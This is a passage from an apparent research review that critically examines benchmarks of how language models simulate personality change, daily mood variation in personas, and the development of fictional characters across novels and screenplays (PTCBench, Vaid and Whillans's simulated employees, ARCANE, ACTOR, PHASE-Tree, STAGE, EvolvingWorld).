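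### Did PTCBench find the right directions?

The evidence that models captured the direction of change is weak. Yu and colleagues compared each model with the average human effects from Bühler and colleagues across 30 pairs of life events and traits. For Claude Sonnet 4, all 30 effect sizes equal the human figure multiplied by a constant for that trait, apart from rounding. The constants are 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-OSS-120b shows the same pattern with larger constants.

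Separate measurements of a model would not match human data in this way, so these figures cannot count as evidence about either model. They also contradict the study's text. According to the text, Claude's conscientiousness and agreeableness fell by more than 12 points after a divorce and its neuroticism rose by more than 14, but the table lists tiny changes in the opposite direction on all three traits.

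The results from the other two models do not support the conclusion either. Gemini's changes had the same sign as the human averages in 16 of the 30 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's did in 9. Guessing would match about 15. Most of the human averages are too close to zero for their sign to be informative. Of the seven that were statistically significant, Gemini matched the sign of five and GPT-4o-mini matched two.

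### Events compared with places

PTCBench includes ordinary places as well as events, which gives it a rough control that BFI-Adapt lacks. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, at least as much as it did after unemployment or graduation. The drop after unemployment is therefore weak evidence of how AutoGen portrays losing a job. GPT-4o-mini on its own changed much less in these places, so the framework's instructions and conversation history probably caused most of AutoGen's drop.

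A further test gave GPT-4o-mini 243 personalities, one for every combination of low, medium and high on the five traits. Personas set to high neuroticism scored 2.7 points lower on that trait after a divorce, but they also scored 2.5 to 3.1 points lower in each of the six places, including home and work. They had started at about 55 out of 60, so they had far more room to fall than to rise, and answering a second questionnaire in almost any context seems to have moved their scores towards the middle. Personas set to low neuroticism did react to the divorce itself, as their neuroticism scores rose by 6.2 points after it, compared with 1.4 points at work.

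### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | BFI-Adapt | PTCBench |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the main comparison | Eleven models, mostly newer | Four older models and two agent frameworks |
| Character | 100 written personas | Mostly the Assistant persona |
| After the event | The model writes a free reflection | The model reads that the situation might influence its answers |
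| Earlier results | Hidden | Scores and some answers shown |
| Questionnaire | BFI, all 44 items together | NEO-FFI, one item at a time |
| Trait score | Average, 1 to 5 | Sum, 12 to 60 |
| Standard deviation for effect sizes | Across people | Probably across repeated runs |

The units explain the most extreme effect sizes, but not the difference in raw change. In BFI-Adapt, scores moved by a quarter of a point or less on average, whereas in PTCBench, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism moved by almost a full point after a divorce. The PTCBench prompt is a likely reason. In it, the model reads an instruction to immerse itself in the situation, a note that the event may affect its reactions, and the earlier scores. People who can guess what result an experimenter wants often produce it, and a model trained to be helpful may do the same.

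A persona's starting traits probably also affect how it changes. The Assistant persona tends to describe itself as conscientious and calm, so a bad event has more room to lower these traits than to raise them. This may be why unemployment lowered conscientiousness in Gemini and GPT-4o-mini but raised it in the personas of BFI-Adapt, some of which started out disorganized or anxious.

A researcher could test these explanations by running both prompts on the same model with the same personas, and including an uneventful day alongside the divorce and the redundancy. Subtracting the change after the uneventful day from the change after each event would leave the change due to the event itself. Repeating the questionnaire in fresh conversations set one, five and ten years later would show whether that change lasts in the model's projections.

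## How simulated people vary from day to day

A character's average behavior leaves out much of what makes the character believable. A nurse may be patient on most shifts and short-tempered after a bad night. A persona that is equally patient every day can match that nurse's average but does not behave like a person. Daily variation also makes development harder to measure. If a researcher questions the 54-year-old nurse on a bad day, the researcher can mistake a passing mood for a change that developed over thirty years.

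### Baselines and carry-over

Psychologists measure daily variation with diary studies, in which people report their feelings or behaviour at least once a day for a week or more. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, describe such data with two equations:

score today = personal baseline + today's deviation

today's deviation = φ × yesterday's deviation + new influences

The carry-over coefficient φ is the fraction of yesterday's deviation from the baseline that remains today. If φ is 0, yesterday's deviation has no effect on today. If φ is 0.35 and a persona is one point below its baseline today, it will be 0.35 points below tomorrow and 0.12 points below the day after, other things being equal. Hamaker and Grasman estimated average coefficients of 0.23 to 0.39 from men's and women's daily feelings about their relationships. They also cite evidence that carry-over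 is stronger in people high in neuroticism, so an anxious persona should take longer to recover from a bad day than a calm one.

Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *What happens at night?*, followed 254 adults in New York and found that moods carried over from evening to morning more strongly than the time between them would predict.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people:

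ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

An ICC of 1 means that nobody varies from day to day, and an ICC of 0 means that everyone has the same baseline.

### Two personas over six days

Suppose two personas rate their engagement at work from 1 to 7 on six days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
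| Nadia | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tom | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Nadia's and Tom's averages are each one point from the overall average of 4, so the between-person variance is 1. Each persona's squared deviations from its own average add up to 4, which gives a within-person variance of 4/6, or 0.67. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.60. Studies with real samples also correct for the small number of days. If a model rated Nadia 5 and Tom 3 every day, their averages would not change, but the ICC would be 1.

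Nadia's deviations are 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. To estimate her carry-over, a researcher multiplies each deviation by the one before it, adds the products (2), and divides by the sum of the first five squared deviations (3) to get 0.67. Tom's deviations are the same six numbers in a different order, and his carry-over is 0. Nadia has good and bad spells, while each of Tom's days is unrelated to the one before. Neither the averages nor the ICC shows this difference.

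Researchers also check whether a persona's score changes for the right reasons. Hamaker and Grasman use typing to show why this is difficult. A person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, yet fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice. To isolate the first relation, researchers compute a within-person correlation by subtracting each person's average from both measures before correlating them.

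### How much real people vary

The human ICC depends on what people report. For momentary states of the Big Five, such as how outgoing someone is being right now, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives ICCs of .18 to .33, so most of the variation is within people. Older adults in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* were steadier, with ICCs of .31 to .55 for behaviour and .54 to .67 for experiences. The amount each person fluctuated was also fairly consistent. For neurotic experiences, it correlated .69 from one week to the next, compared with .96 for people's averages.

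Workplace measures fall in between. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* (Podsakoff, Spoelma and colleagues, 2019) combined 222 studies with over a million observations. The within-person share of variance averaged .52, but random error in each day's answers inflates that figure. A re-analysis, *What Predicts Within-Variance After Correcting for Measurement Error?* (2025), lowered it to .41, an ICC of .59.

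### Three hundred simulated employees

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) is the largest test of daily variation in personas. It tracks four states in 300 simulated employees over six workdays: work engagement, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety (the feeling that it is safe to speak up or make mistakes).

Vaid and Whillans built the employees from published research on people:

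1. Software drew each persona's Big Five scores at random from a distribution with the averages, spreads and correlations found in human studies.
2. It calculated a baseline for each state from those traits, using published estimates of how strongly they are related. More conscientious personas, for example, received a higher baseline for engagement.
3. It divided the standard deviation σ of each state into a between-person part, σ√ICC, and a within-person part, σ√(1 − ICC). With an ICC of .75, these are 0.87σ and 0.5σ.
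4. It drew daily indicators, which are facts about each persona's working day, without specifying how they should affect the four states.
5. One language model wrote a portrait of each persona and a narrative of each day.

Other models then played the personas. Each received the same portrait and narrative and rated the four states as the person would at 5:30 pm. Vaid and Whillans ran 36 models from nine developers, and 34 produced complete data. The models whose sizes are public have between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

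| What Vaid and Whillans compared with human research | Result |
|---|---|
| Direction of relations between traits and average states | 84.3% correct on average |
| Split between between-person and within-person variance | 26 of 34 models matched |
| Use of the ends of the rating scale | 34 of 34 matched |
| Direction of daily indicators' effects on states | 72.6% correct |
| Strength of those effects (within-person correlation) | About .05, against .20 to .70 in people |
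| Averages and spreads, and relations among the four states | Few models matched |

Models passed the harder tests even less often than the last row suggests. Six tests checked whether the ratings had the statistical structure of human diaries, and no model passed more than three. The leaderboard records 70 passes across all 34 models, 60 of them on the tests of variance split and use of the scale. The other four tests had 10 passes out of a possible 136.

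### Results that the prompt partly supplies

The two most favourable results are weaker than they look because the prompt gives the model the persona's baseline and typical range for each state. A model that stays within that range will produce roughly the right amount of daily variation, even if it could not estimate that amount without the prompt.

The agreement on traits has the same problem. Vaid and Whillans calculated the baselines from the traits, so a model that repeated the baseline every day would reproduce most of the expected relations. They tested a prompt without the baseline, but they report its effect on the daily correlations rather than on these two results. Repeating the whole test without the baseline would show how much the models themselves contribute.

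The target for day-to-day variance may also be too low. The four states in the benchmark have an ICC of about .75, so only about a quarter of their variance is within persons. *The association between day-to-day stress experiences, recovery, and work engagement* reports an ICC of .38 for engagement among office workers, and *The Daily Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Work Engagement of Nurses* reports .54 among nurses. Trust in a team may well be steadier than engagement, but a model that matches the benchmark on engagement probably makes its personas vary too little from day to day.

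### Why daily events have so little effect

The models usually moved a state in the right direction, but the within-person correlations were close to what chance alone would produce with 1,800 simulated days. Daily indicators explained well under 1 percent of the variation in the personas' states, compared with 4 to 49 percent in people.

Vaid and Whillans offer several explanations. A model may report its estimate of the most typical answer rather than one of the many a real person might give, and post-training may discourage extreme ratings. The supplied baseline may also pull each day's rating towards it, but removing the baseline only improved the share of correct directions, from 71 to 77 percent, and did not strengthen the correlation.

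They also argue that a high ICC limits the correlation because it leaves little daily variation to explain, but a correlation does not depend on the size of the variation. If Nadia's engagement rose by exactly 0.1 points after every productive meeting and never otherwise changed, her within-person variance would be tiny but the correlation would be 1. Low variance weakens a correlation only if random error is large by comparison. Here the error was small, since repeated ratings of the same narratives had a reliability of .97. If that figure includes differences between personas, error makes up about 12 percent of the within-person variance, which would lower a correlation by only about 6 percent.

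The narratives are a more likely cause. All the models read the same narratives and showed the same weakness, regardless of size or developer. If the model that wrote the narratives mentioned a heavy workload only in passing, no reader could recover its full effect. Vaid and Whillans suggest more vivid narratives as one possible remedy. They also had models rate exhaustion, fatigue and flow (deep absorption in a task) from the same narratives, and the correlations rose from .023 to between .058 and .075. They attribute the rise to the lower ICCs of these states, but the narratives may contain more clues about tiredness than about trust. Asking people to rate the narratives would help identify the cause, because the writing would be at fault if their ratings were also almost unrelated to the indicators.

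### Larger models are not more realistic

Vaid and Whillans ranked the models by how closely the size of their daily variation matched the human target:

error = |log(simulated within-person SD / human within-person SD)|

Gemma-2-27B, a medium-sized open model, had the smallest error at 0.043, which with natural logarithms is a difference of about 4 percent. GPT-5.5 came second at 0.061. Gemma-3-4B had the largest error at 0.427, which means that the standard deviation was too large or too small by a factor of about 1.5.

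Model size had no consistent effect on the error in daily variation. The error fell from 0.427 to 0.065 as Gemma 3 grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, but rose from 0.145 to 0.354 as Llama 3.1 grew from 8 billion to 70 billion. Agreement on the direction of trait relations hardly varied with size, and models with smaller errors in daily variation did not reliably have better agreement (the two measures correlated at only about .17 across models). Since the prompt states each persona's typical range, the ranking may partly reflect how literally a model follows that range, which need not improve with size.

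### When everyone reacts alike

A simulation can match the human ICC even if all its personas respond to events in the same way. If Nadia and Tom both lost one point after every difficult meeting, the ICC might still match, but real colleagues would differ in how much the meeting bothered them. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, therefore propose measuring how strongly particular people react to particular situations, in addition to the ICC. Personas have been found to differ too little in how they change after major life events, and this test would show whether the same is true on ordinary days.

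Harry and Feng also tested personas whose prompts did not give a typical daily range. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate 1,667 Reddit users, each in three communities. When the prompt described a fixed trait and left out the community, differences between personas accounted for 91 percent of the variance in Big Five scores, which is unsurprising because the personas had little to react to. Naming the community lowered this share only to 80 percent.

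Harry and Feng estimate that differences between people account for only about 1 percent of the variation in real users' scores, but that figure is a poor standard for judging personas. The scores come from *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o filled in questionnaires as if it had written each post, using two methods of analysing the text. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average, so much of the apparent change within users is probably measurement error. Personas, at 80 percent, are still far too stable compared with the 18 to 33 percent found for people's momentary states.

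Harry and Feng had more success when they grouped users with similar trait scores into a few typical profiles. For each user and community, software chose the profile that fitted best, and the model played it. The average between-person share fell to 29 percent, but the simulated users' reactions still had almost no correlation (.004) with those of the particular people they represented.

### From days to years

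Realistic day-to-day variation would make long-term extrapolations easier to test. Researchers could simulate a few weeks of the nurse's life at 24 and at 54 and compare the two baselines, instead of relying on one answer at each age. They would also know how large a difference between the two ages ordinary daily variation could produce.

But a model could reproduce daily life perfectly without having an implicit theory of change. In the two equations above, the baseline stays fixed and every deviation fades. With a carry-over of 0.35, less than a thousandth of a bad day's effect remains after a week. Development requires the baseline to move, but Vaid and Whillans's prompt supplies the baseline each day. Even if the baselines for these states moved, personality might not be the cause; the nurse may be more engaged at 54 because she works on a better ward.

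Some psychologists think that repeated daily experiences gradually shift the baseline. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* describes one such account, the TESSERA framework, in which a reserved person who often acts more outgoing than usual, and is rewarded for it, slowly becomes more outgoing. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, an eight-week programme raised participants' weekly states as well as their trait scores. A model that followed this theory would shift the nurse's baseline with her repeated behaviour as well as her age.

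Six days are too few to test even the carry-over part of such a theory, as Vaid and Whillans acknowledge. A run of good days raises a person's six-day average, which makes those days look less unusual and biases the carry-over estimate downwards. With many people and a true carry-over of 0.35, the expected estimate from six days is only about 0.05. In addition, the rating prompt includes only the current day's narrative, so yesterday can affect today's rating only if that narrative mentions it.

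Psychologists link daily variation to change over years with measurement bursts, which are periods of daily questions separated by weeks, months or years (Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues, *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology*, 2026). Lücke and colleagues used three bursts of 14 days, nine months apart. Researchers could have a model simulate the same schedule without giving it the later baselines, then compare its personas' baselines, daily variation and carry-over with those of the real participants. In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), Vaid and Whillans call for tests against real data that the model has not seen, including the known effects of past changes at work.

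## Whether models follow a fictional character's development

A novel records how a character changes and the events and thoughts behind the change, so researchers can check a model's portrayal of the character at each stage against the text. They can't do this with a persona made up for a prompt, such as a nurse. The task also differs from predicting how people age, because a model has to learn from the story, rather than from general knowledge about ageing, that Harry Potter becomes more forgiving.

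### Tests that hold a character still

Most tests of role-playing compare a model with one fixed description of the character. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier benchmarks and finds that only one, a set of Harry Potter dialogues, tests whether behaviour changes over the story. Two of the others, both from 2024, are typical. InCharacter asks the character psychological interview questions and scores whether the answers match the character's known personality traits. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, scores speaking style, conversational skill and consistency from one turn to the next.

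A model can score well on tests that use a fixed character profile without ever showing the character grow. Suppose a character is timid for ten chapters and brave for the next ten, and the profile, written by someone who has finished the book, describes him as brave. A model that plays him as brave throughout always matches the profile, while a model that follows the book matches it only half the time, because the scoring counts his growth as inconsistency. Fixed profiles are better suited to detecting when a model loses its assigned persona over many turns.

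### What a character knows, and when

*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) took a first step towards testing development by placing each character at one moment in the story. It contains 10,895 software-generated test items about 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. For example, first-year Harry should not be able to say who his wife is. When asked at Christmas whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak, Ron should say yes and Hermione no, because only Ron was there. Some questions contain a false premise, such as that Harry is in Slytherin, which the character should correct.

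Ahn and colleagues found substantial errors even in GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time. But in their test, only what the character should know changes with the point in the story. A separate personality score measures how well an answer reflects the character's enduring traits, using the same standard throughout. A model could therefore give a first-year Harry the temperament of a grown man without losing points, as long as his memories were right.

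Knowing what a character knows also does little to help a model act as the character would at that stage. Ahn and colleagues reduced errors by making the model first work out when a scene happens and whether the character was present. When Song and colleagues adapted this method for their test of behaviour, it changed the scores of six models by at most 0.7 points out of 100. But the prompts already named the chapter, so the extra step had little to add.

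### One question at every stage

ARCANE, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, tests whether a character's behaviour changes at the right time. It describes development as a set of character arcs. Each arc follows one psychological axis, such as a value or a relationship, and divides the story into phases. In one arc, Harry moves from punitive justice in Book 1 to empathic forgiveness in Book 5.

Language models do most of the construction:

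1. A model goes through the novel chapter by chapter in two separate passes. One pass lists events that affect the character psychologically, and the other describes the character's state of mind.
2. The model proposes axes of change from each pass, then merges the two sets and drops axes that look like a product of one pass alone.
3. Three model critics review each arc from different literary perspectives. For the novels in the evaluation set, human readers also vote, and an arc stays if at least two of them accept it.
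4. A model writes probes for each arc. A probe is a scenario and a question, with a separate reference answer for every phase that gives the character's action and the thought behind it. Further checks remove answers that are out of character or belong to a clearly different phase.

The human readers accepted 205 of 223 arcs. They rejected one about Fernand Mondego and Edmond Dantès in *The Count of Monte Cristo* because it wrongly stated that the two men never meet. The votes suggest that most arcs are acceptable, but they do not reliably separate good arcs from poor ones. Readers agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, and chance alone would produce 76 percent agreement because 86 percent of their votes were "valid". They had also seen the critics' opinions before voting.

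In one of Harry's probes, a former bully gets in touch ten years later and asks him for help. Harry refuses in an early phase, hesitates in a middle one and agrees in a late one. The scenario and question stay the same, so the model has to infer which phase of Harry's development it is playing.

The scenarios are at three distances from the book:

- In-Scenario probes use a scene from the novel.
- In-World probes put the character in a new situation in the novel's own setting.
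- Out-of-World probes move the character to another time or place. Anna Karenina, for example, attends a village harvest supper where two households quarrel over a strip of meadow. At the start of her arc she steps in and proposes that they share it. A phase later she offers a mild compromise, careful not to hold the gaze of the man she secretly favours.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores the answers from 1 to 100 in four ways. Three of the scores are given for each phase separately, and measure whether the action matches the reference, whether the reasoning does, and whether the reference thought would lead to that action. For the fourth, the trajectory score, the judge sees the answers for all phases together and rates whether the character changes in the right direction and at the right points. A model that made Harry hesitate at every age could score fairly well on individual phases,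 but should get a low trajectory score.

### Scores with and without the arc

The evaluation set has 205 arcs and 1,754 probes for 25 characters from *Harry Potter*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. Song and colleagues gave each model six kinds of context. The plainest contained only the character's name and the current chapter. Others added summaries of the last five chapters, six passages retrieved from the book so far, both, or the hints adapted from TimeChara. The last gave the arc up to the current chapter, with later phases hidden.

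| Model | Name and chapter only | Best context without the arc | Arc so far | Gain from the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 4.7 |
| ARCANE-8B | 43.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ARCANE-32B | 49.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

All but two of the models got their best overall score when given the character's arc, which beat the next best context by 2.2 to 8.4 points. The two models that gained most were ones Song and colleagues had trained on arcs from other novels. The four general-purpose models gained at most 4.7 points. The two exceptions, HER-32B and CoSER-70B, are role-playing models from other teams, and they scored slightly higher with retrieved passages than with the arc.

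The gain was larger for situations further from the novel. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, 5.2 on new situations in the same world and 7.7 on situations outside that world. A retrieved passage often contains the answer for a scene from the novel, but no passage describes Anna at a harvest supper, so the answer has to be inferred from what kind of person she is by then.

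### A label is nearly enough

The content of the arc matters more than its format. In one experiment, when Song and colleagues replaced the arc with that of another character from the same novel, Qwen3-32B and ARCANE-32B did no better than when given only the character's name and chapter.

In another test, they cut the arc to about a fortieth of its length, leaving only the name of each axis and the number and label of the current phase. Anna's first phase, for instance, is labeled "Socially fused mediator". DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full arc, while ARCANE-32B kept only about half of its gain. The general-purpose models could apparently play a stage about as well from a few words as from a full description. They had more trouble identifying the character's current stage.

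### Famous books and obscure ones

Models' training data includes a great deal about Harry Potter, so they might recall his development rather than follow it. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. The arc again produced the best score in all six models, with gains of 3.8 to 12.5 points. On the original five books, the average gain was smallest for *Harry Potter*, at 3.0 points, and slightly larger for supporting characters than for central ones.

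These results make it unlikely that the arc helps only by prompting models to recall books they have learned well. But both Victorian novels are free online and were probably in the training data, so the results don't show how models handle an unfamiliar story. A newly written novel would be a better test of that.

### What training adds

Song and colleagues trained ARCANE-32B from Qwen3-32B in two steps, using twelve novels outside the evaluation set. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer the answer for the right phase of a character over one from a neighbouring phase. The second step taught it finer distinctions between phases. After the first step, its Don Quixote still spoke as a knight in his repentant phase, but after the second he stopped doing so and turned to his family.

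The training mainly taught the model to use an arc it had been given. On Out-of-World probes, training raised the trajectory score by 18.1 points, from 41.7 to 59.8, when the prompt included the arc, but by only 6.5 points when it didn't. If the model had learned how characters tend to develop, the score without the arc should have risen more.

A further round of training used the three phase scores as a reward and raised the overall score from 60.2 to 68.2. The rewarded scores improved by about nine points under each of three judge models. The trajectory score, which was not part of the reward, rose by 5.7 points under one judge and fell by 5.0 and 5.8 under the other two. So a model can get better at portraying each stage of a character's life without clearly getting better at portraying the change between stages.

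### Models that barely change the character

The trajectory score also has a weakness. Song and colleagues tested the score by reversing the order of a model's answers, so that the late Harry's reply took the place of the early Harry's. All the answers came from prompts that included the arc.

| Order of the answers | ARCANE-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Shuffled | 44.7 | 53.2 |
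| Reversed | 30.5 | 48.2 |

Reversing the order of the answers lowered ARCANE-32B's trajectory score by 23 points but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 6, probably because DeepSeek's answers differed little between phases. In the original order, the two models had almost the same score. A character who barely changes can therefore still score about as well as one who changes in roughly the right way, which is the problem ARCANE was meant to solve.

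A separate check on 150 probes supports this reading. A coding model classified Qwen3-32B's answers as substantially different across phases in only 10.5 percent of cases, even with the arc, compared with 65.3 percent for ARCANE-32B. Qwen's answers were similar partly because it tended to describe the character from outside. When Song and colleagues told it to speak in the first person, the share of substantially different answers rose to 62.2 percent, but its score for matching the references fell from 53.8 to 50.0.

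### When models write the answers as well

The most serious objection to ARCANE is that the same process produces both the arcs and the reference answers. A model that receives the arc therefore sees much of the material that another model used to write the correct answers. The pattern of gains is consistent with this objection, since the gain is largest for Out-of-World probes, where the references depend most on the arc, and smallest for scenes where the novel itself determines the answer.

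Song and colleagues checked the judging in several ways. Human readers found 87 percent of 70 judgments plausible, though they saw the judge's scores before deciding. Three other judge models agreed on which of four combinations of model and context was best and which was worst. These checks support the judge's scores, but they don't establish whether the reference answers are true to the novels.

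In one small blind study, three readers who knew *Harry Potter* examined 15 reference answers for Ron Weasley without seeing his arc, and a majority found each one defensible. They also compared Qwen3-32B's answers with and without the arc. The answers with the arc won seven of the 11 comparisons that had a majority verdict, including all five on Out-of-World probes. This is mild evidence that the gain is real, but it concerns one character, and seven out of 11 is compatible with chance. A stronger test would use arcs and reference answers written independently by people who know the books.

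### What the gain says about a theory of change

If the gain is at least partly real, models use a trajectory better when it is stated than when they have to infer it from episodes. This counts against the idea that models have a strong implicit theory of how people change. A reader with such a theory would not need a label for the phase to expect Harry to judge people less harshly after losing Sirius and learning what Snape had lived through.

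The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because six short passages and five chapter summaries cover a small part of a long novel, while the arc condenses everything so far. A model might infer the trajectory well from the full text. Also, all the general-purpose models in the main comparison are open-weight, and stronger closed models may do better.

The arcs themselves came from models. When a prompt asked directly how each chapter affected a character, a model produced accounts of development that readers mostly accepted. Models can therefore recognize development when they analyse a story, but they don't reliably act on it when they play the character. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a similar gap between its estimates of loneliness by age and the way it played individual Italians.

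### Choosing what a character does next

Multiple-choice tests leave less room for a judge's opinion. In *ACTOR*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) took characters' actions from 143 literary works and had a model write three alternatives to each that suited the situation but not the character. The model under test then had to pick the real action from the four. It received a profile of the character, updated to that point in the story, along with earlier actions and the current scene. The researchers removed names and titles to make the books harder to recognize.

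Qwen-2.5-14B answered 77.0 percent of 17,560 questions correctly and Qwen-3-32B answered 78.3 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Training on similar choices raised the 14B model's score to 86.0 percent. CoSER-8B and HER-32B, two models trained specially for role-play, scored 57.4 and 65.7 percent. This suggests that a model that is good at sounding like a character may not be good at predicting what the character will do.

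One case is recognizably the end of *A Christmas Carol*. A man who used to be cold and dismissive of the poor has become generous, and he pretends to be stern when his clerk arrives late. Qwen-2.5-7B chose to have him punish the clerk, while the version that Gao and colleagues trained chose to have him raise the clerk's salary, as he does in the book. The prompt included evidence of his reform, but the original model's answer fit his more striking earlier self.

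Most questions don't test development so directly. The wrong answers are actions the character would not take, rather than actions from earlier in the character's life. If they came from the character's own past, a model would have to track the character's development to choose correctly. Removing the record of a character's most important past actions changed the accuracy of the two trained Qwen models by at most half a percentage point. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the updated profile already contains much of the same information.

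### Rules for when a character may change

Models do not reliably track a character's development on their own, so some researchers have built systems to do it. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*, who starts out sarcastic and afraid of commitment and ends up as a trusting husband. A model that has him joke about commitment in scenes from his marriage gets his voice right but portrays him as he was several seasons earlier.

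PHASE-Tree stores a character in four layers. Facts such as name and backstory never change. The other layers hold lasting traits and circumstances, what the character has learned in the current scene, and the mood of the moment. After each episode a model proposes changes to the lasting layer, and fixed rules decide whether there is enough evidence:

| What would change | Evidence required |
|---|---|
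| Personality or speaking style | 16 episodes, with at least 6 highly significant events |
| Behavioural tendencies | 3 episodes, plus a minimum of highly significant events |
| Relationships, occupation or hobbies | 1 highly significant event or 2 of medium significance |

A waiting period between changes to the same field also stops a character from flipping back and forth. The ordering matches the human data, in which a divorce ends a marriage at once but hardly changes the average person's traits. But Tang and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to suit the pace of a television series. The system therefore follows an explicit theory of change supplied by its designers, and its success would reveal little about how the model would project change on its own.

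The researchers tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could write a character's next line in *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 rated each line from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the character's current profile and how well it fit the conversation. A third score, with a maximum of 1, measured how close the line's meaning was to that of the real line.

| What the model receives | Fit with profile | Fit with conversation | Similarity to real line |
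|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the character | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.268 |
| Rewritten profile, never updated | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.275 |
| Layered profile, never updated | 2.90 | 3.33 | 0.271 |
| Layered profile, updated between episodes | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.271 |
| Full system, also updated within scenes | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.314 |

The full system came first on all three measures and beat the other prompting methods that Tang and colleagues tried. But updating the character between episodes added almost nothing by itself, and the result was still slightly worse than an ordinary profile that never changes. Nearly all of the improvement came from tracking what had just happened in the scene. Long-term development may still matter to the characters, but most lines in a sitcom respond to the previous line, and few depend on how someone has grown over several seasons. A test limited to scenes like Chandler's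 marriage would better measure the value of long-term updates.

### When errors build up

A system that updates a character repeatedly can also build on its own mistakes. *STAGE* (2026) measures this with 151 film screenplays in English and Chinese. At successive checkpoints in a film, a model receives a character's previous state (goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints) and the events since then, writes the new state and lists the changes. Depending on the condition, the previous state is either a version that has passed review or the model's own earlier answer.

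The table shows the percentage of new developments that each model captured, with half credit for partial answers.

| Model | From the reviewed state | From its own answers | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.4 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 57.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3 | 44.8 | 7.5 |
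| Qwen3-8B | 42.5 | 31.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 23.2 | 13.6 |

Every model did worse when it relied on its own answers, and within the Qwen and Llama families the drop was smaller for larger models. The models mostly left things out rather than getting them wrong. For GPT-5.5, the share of statements about the current state that contradicted the screenplay rose only from 0.42 to 0.45 percent. The researchers call these omissions silent forgetting, and they are hard to notice in use because a character who has lost part of her past can still sound consistent.

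The loss for the best models is small, but the films have only about seven checkpoints per character, and a novel or a simulated life would need many more updates. Even with a reviewed starting point, GPT-5.5 missed about a fifth of the new developments, so accumulated error is not its main problem. Replacing the names in the screenplays had no reliable effect on these scores, although a model could still recognize a famous plot.

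A role-playing task in *STAGE* also shows that a model can play a character fluently without using the character's memories faithfully. With only a short description of the character and no memories of the story, models scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for fidelity to the character, but between 1.5 and 1.8 for faithful use of the character's memories. Supplying all the memories up to that point in the story raised the second score to between 3.6 and 5.0.

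### Continuing the story

All these tests check whether a model keeps up with changes an author has already written. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to extrapolation. Its system starts from a point in a book and lets models continue the story for up to 20 scenes, updating the characters after each one. A hidden record stores weak signs of change until there are enough to alter a character's profile. The model decides when there are enough, whereas PHASE-Tree uses fixed thresholds.

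Zong and colleagues compared their system with BookWorld, an earlier one, using the same models in both. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, their system scored 78.9 out of 100 for justified profile changes, compared with 37.0 for BookWorld, and 66.3 for smooth development, compared with 30.6. BookWorld updates only a few parts of a character, such as current goals, so it was bound to score badly on changes to the whole profile.

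The new story soon departs from the book, so there is no correct development to compare it with. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether each change is justified and gradual. A high score therefore reflects agreement between two models about how characters change, and both may have learned the same conventions from the same novels.

Researchers could test extrapolation against a known answer by using a novel that no model was trained on. They would give the model the first third, ask it to predict how the main characters will have changed by the end, and compare its predictions with what the author wrote. They would also need to compare the model with a simple rule, such as always predicting improvement. In ARCANE's evaluation set, 124 of the 205 arcs move towards a healthier or wiser position and 44 entrench or deepen a flaw, so that rule would be right about 60 percent of the time without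 using any information about the characters.

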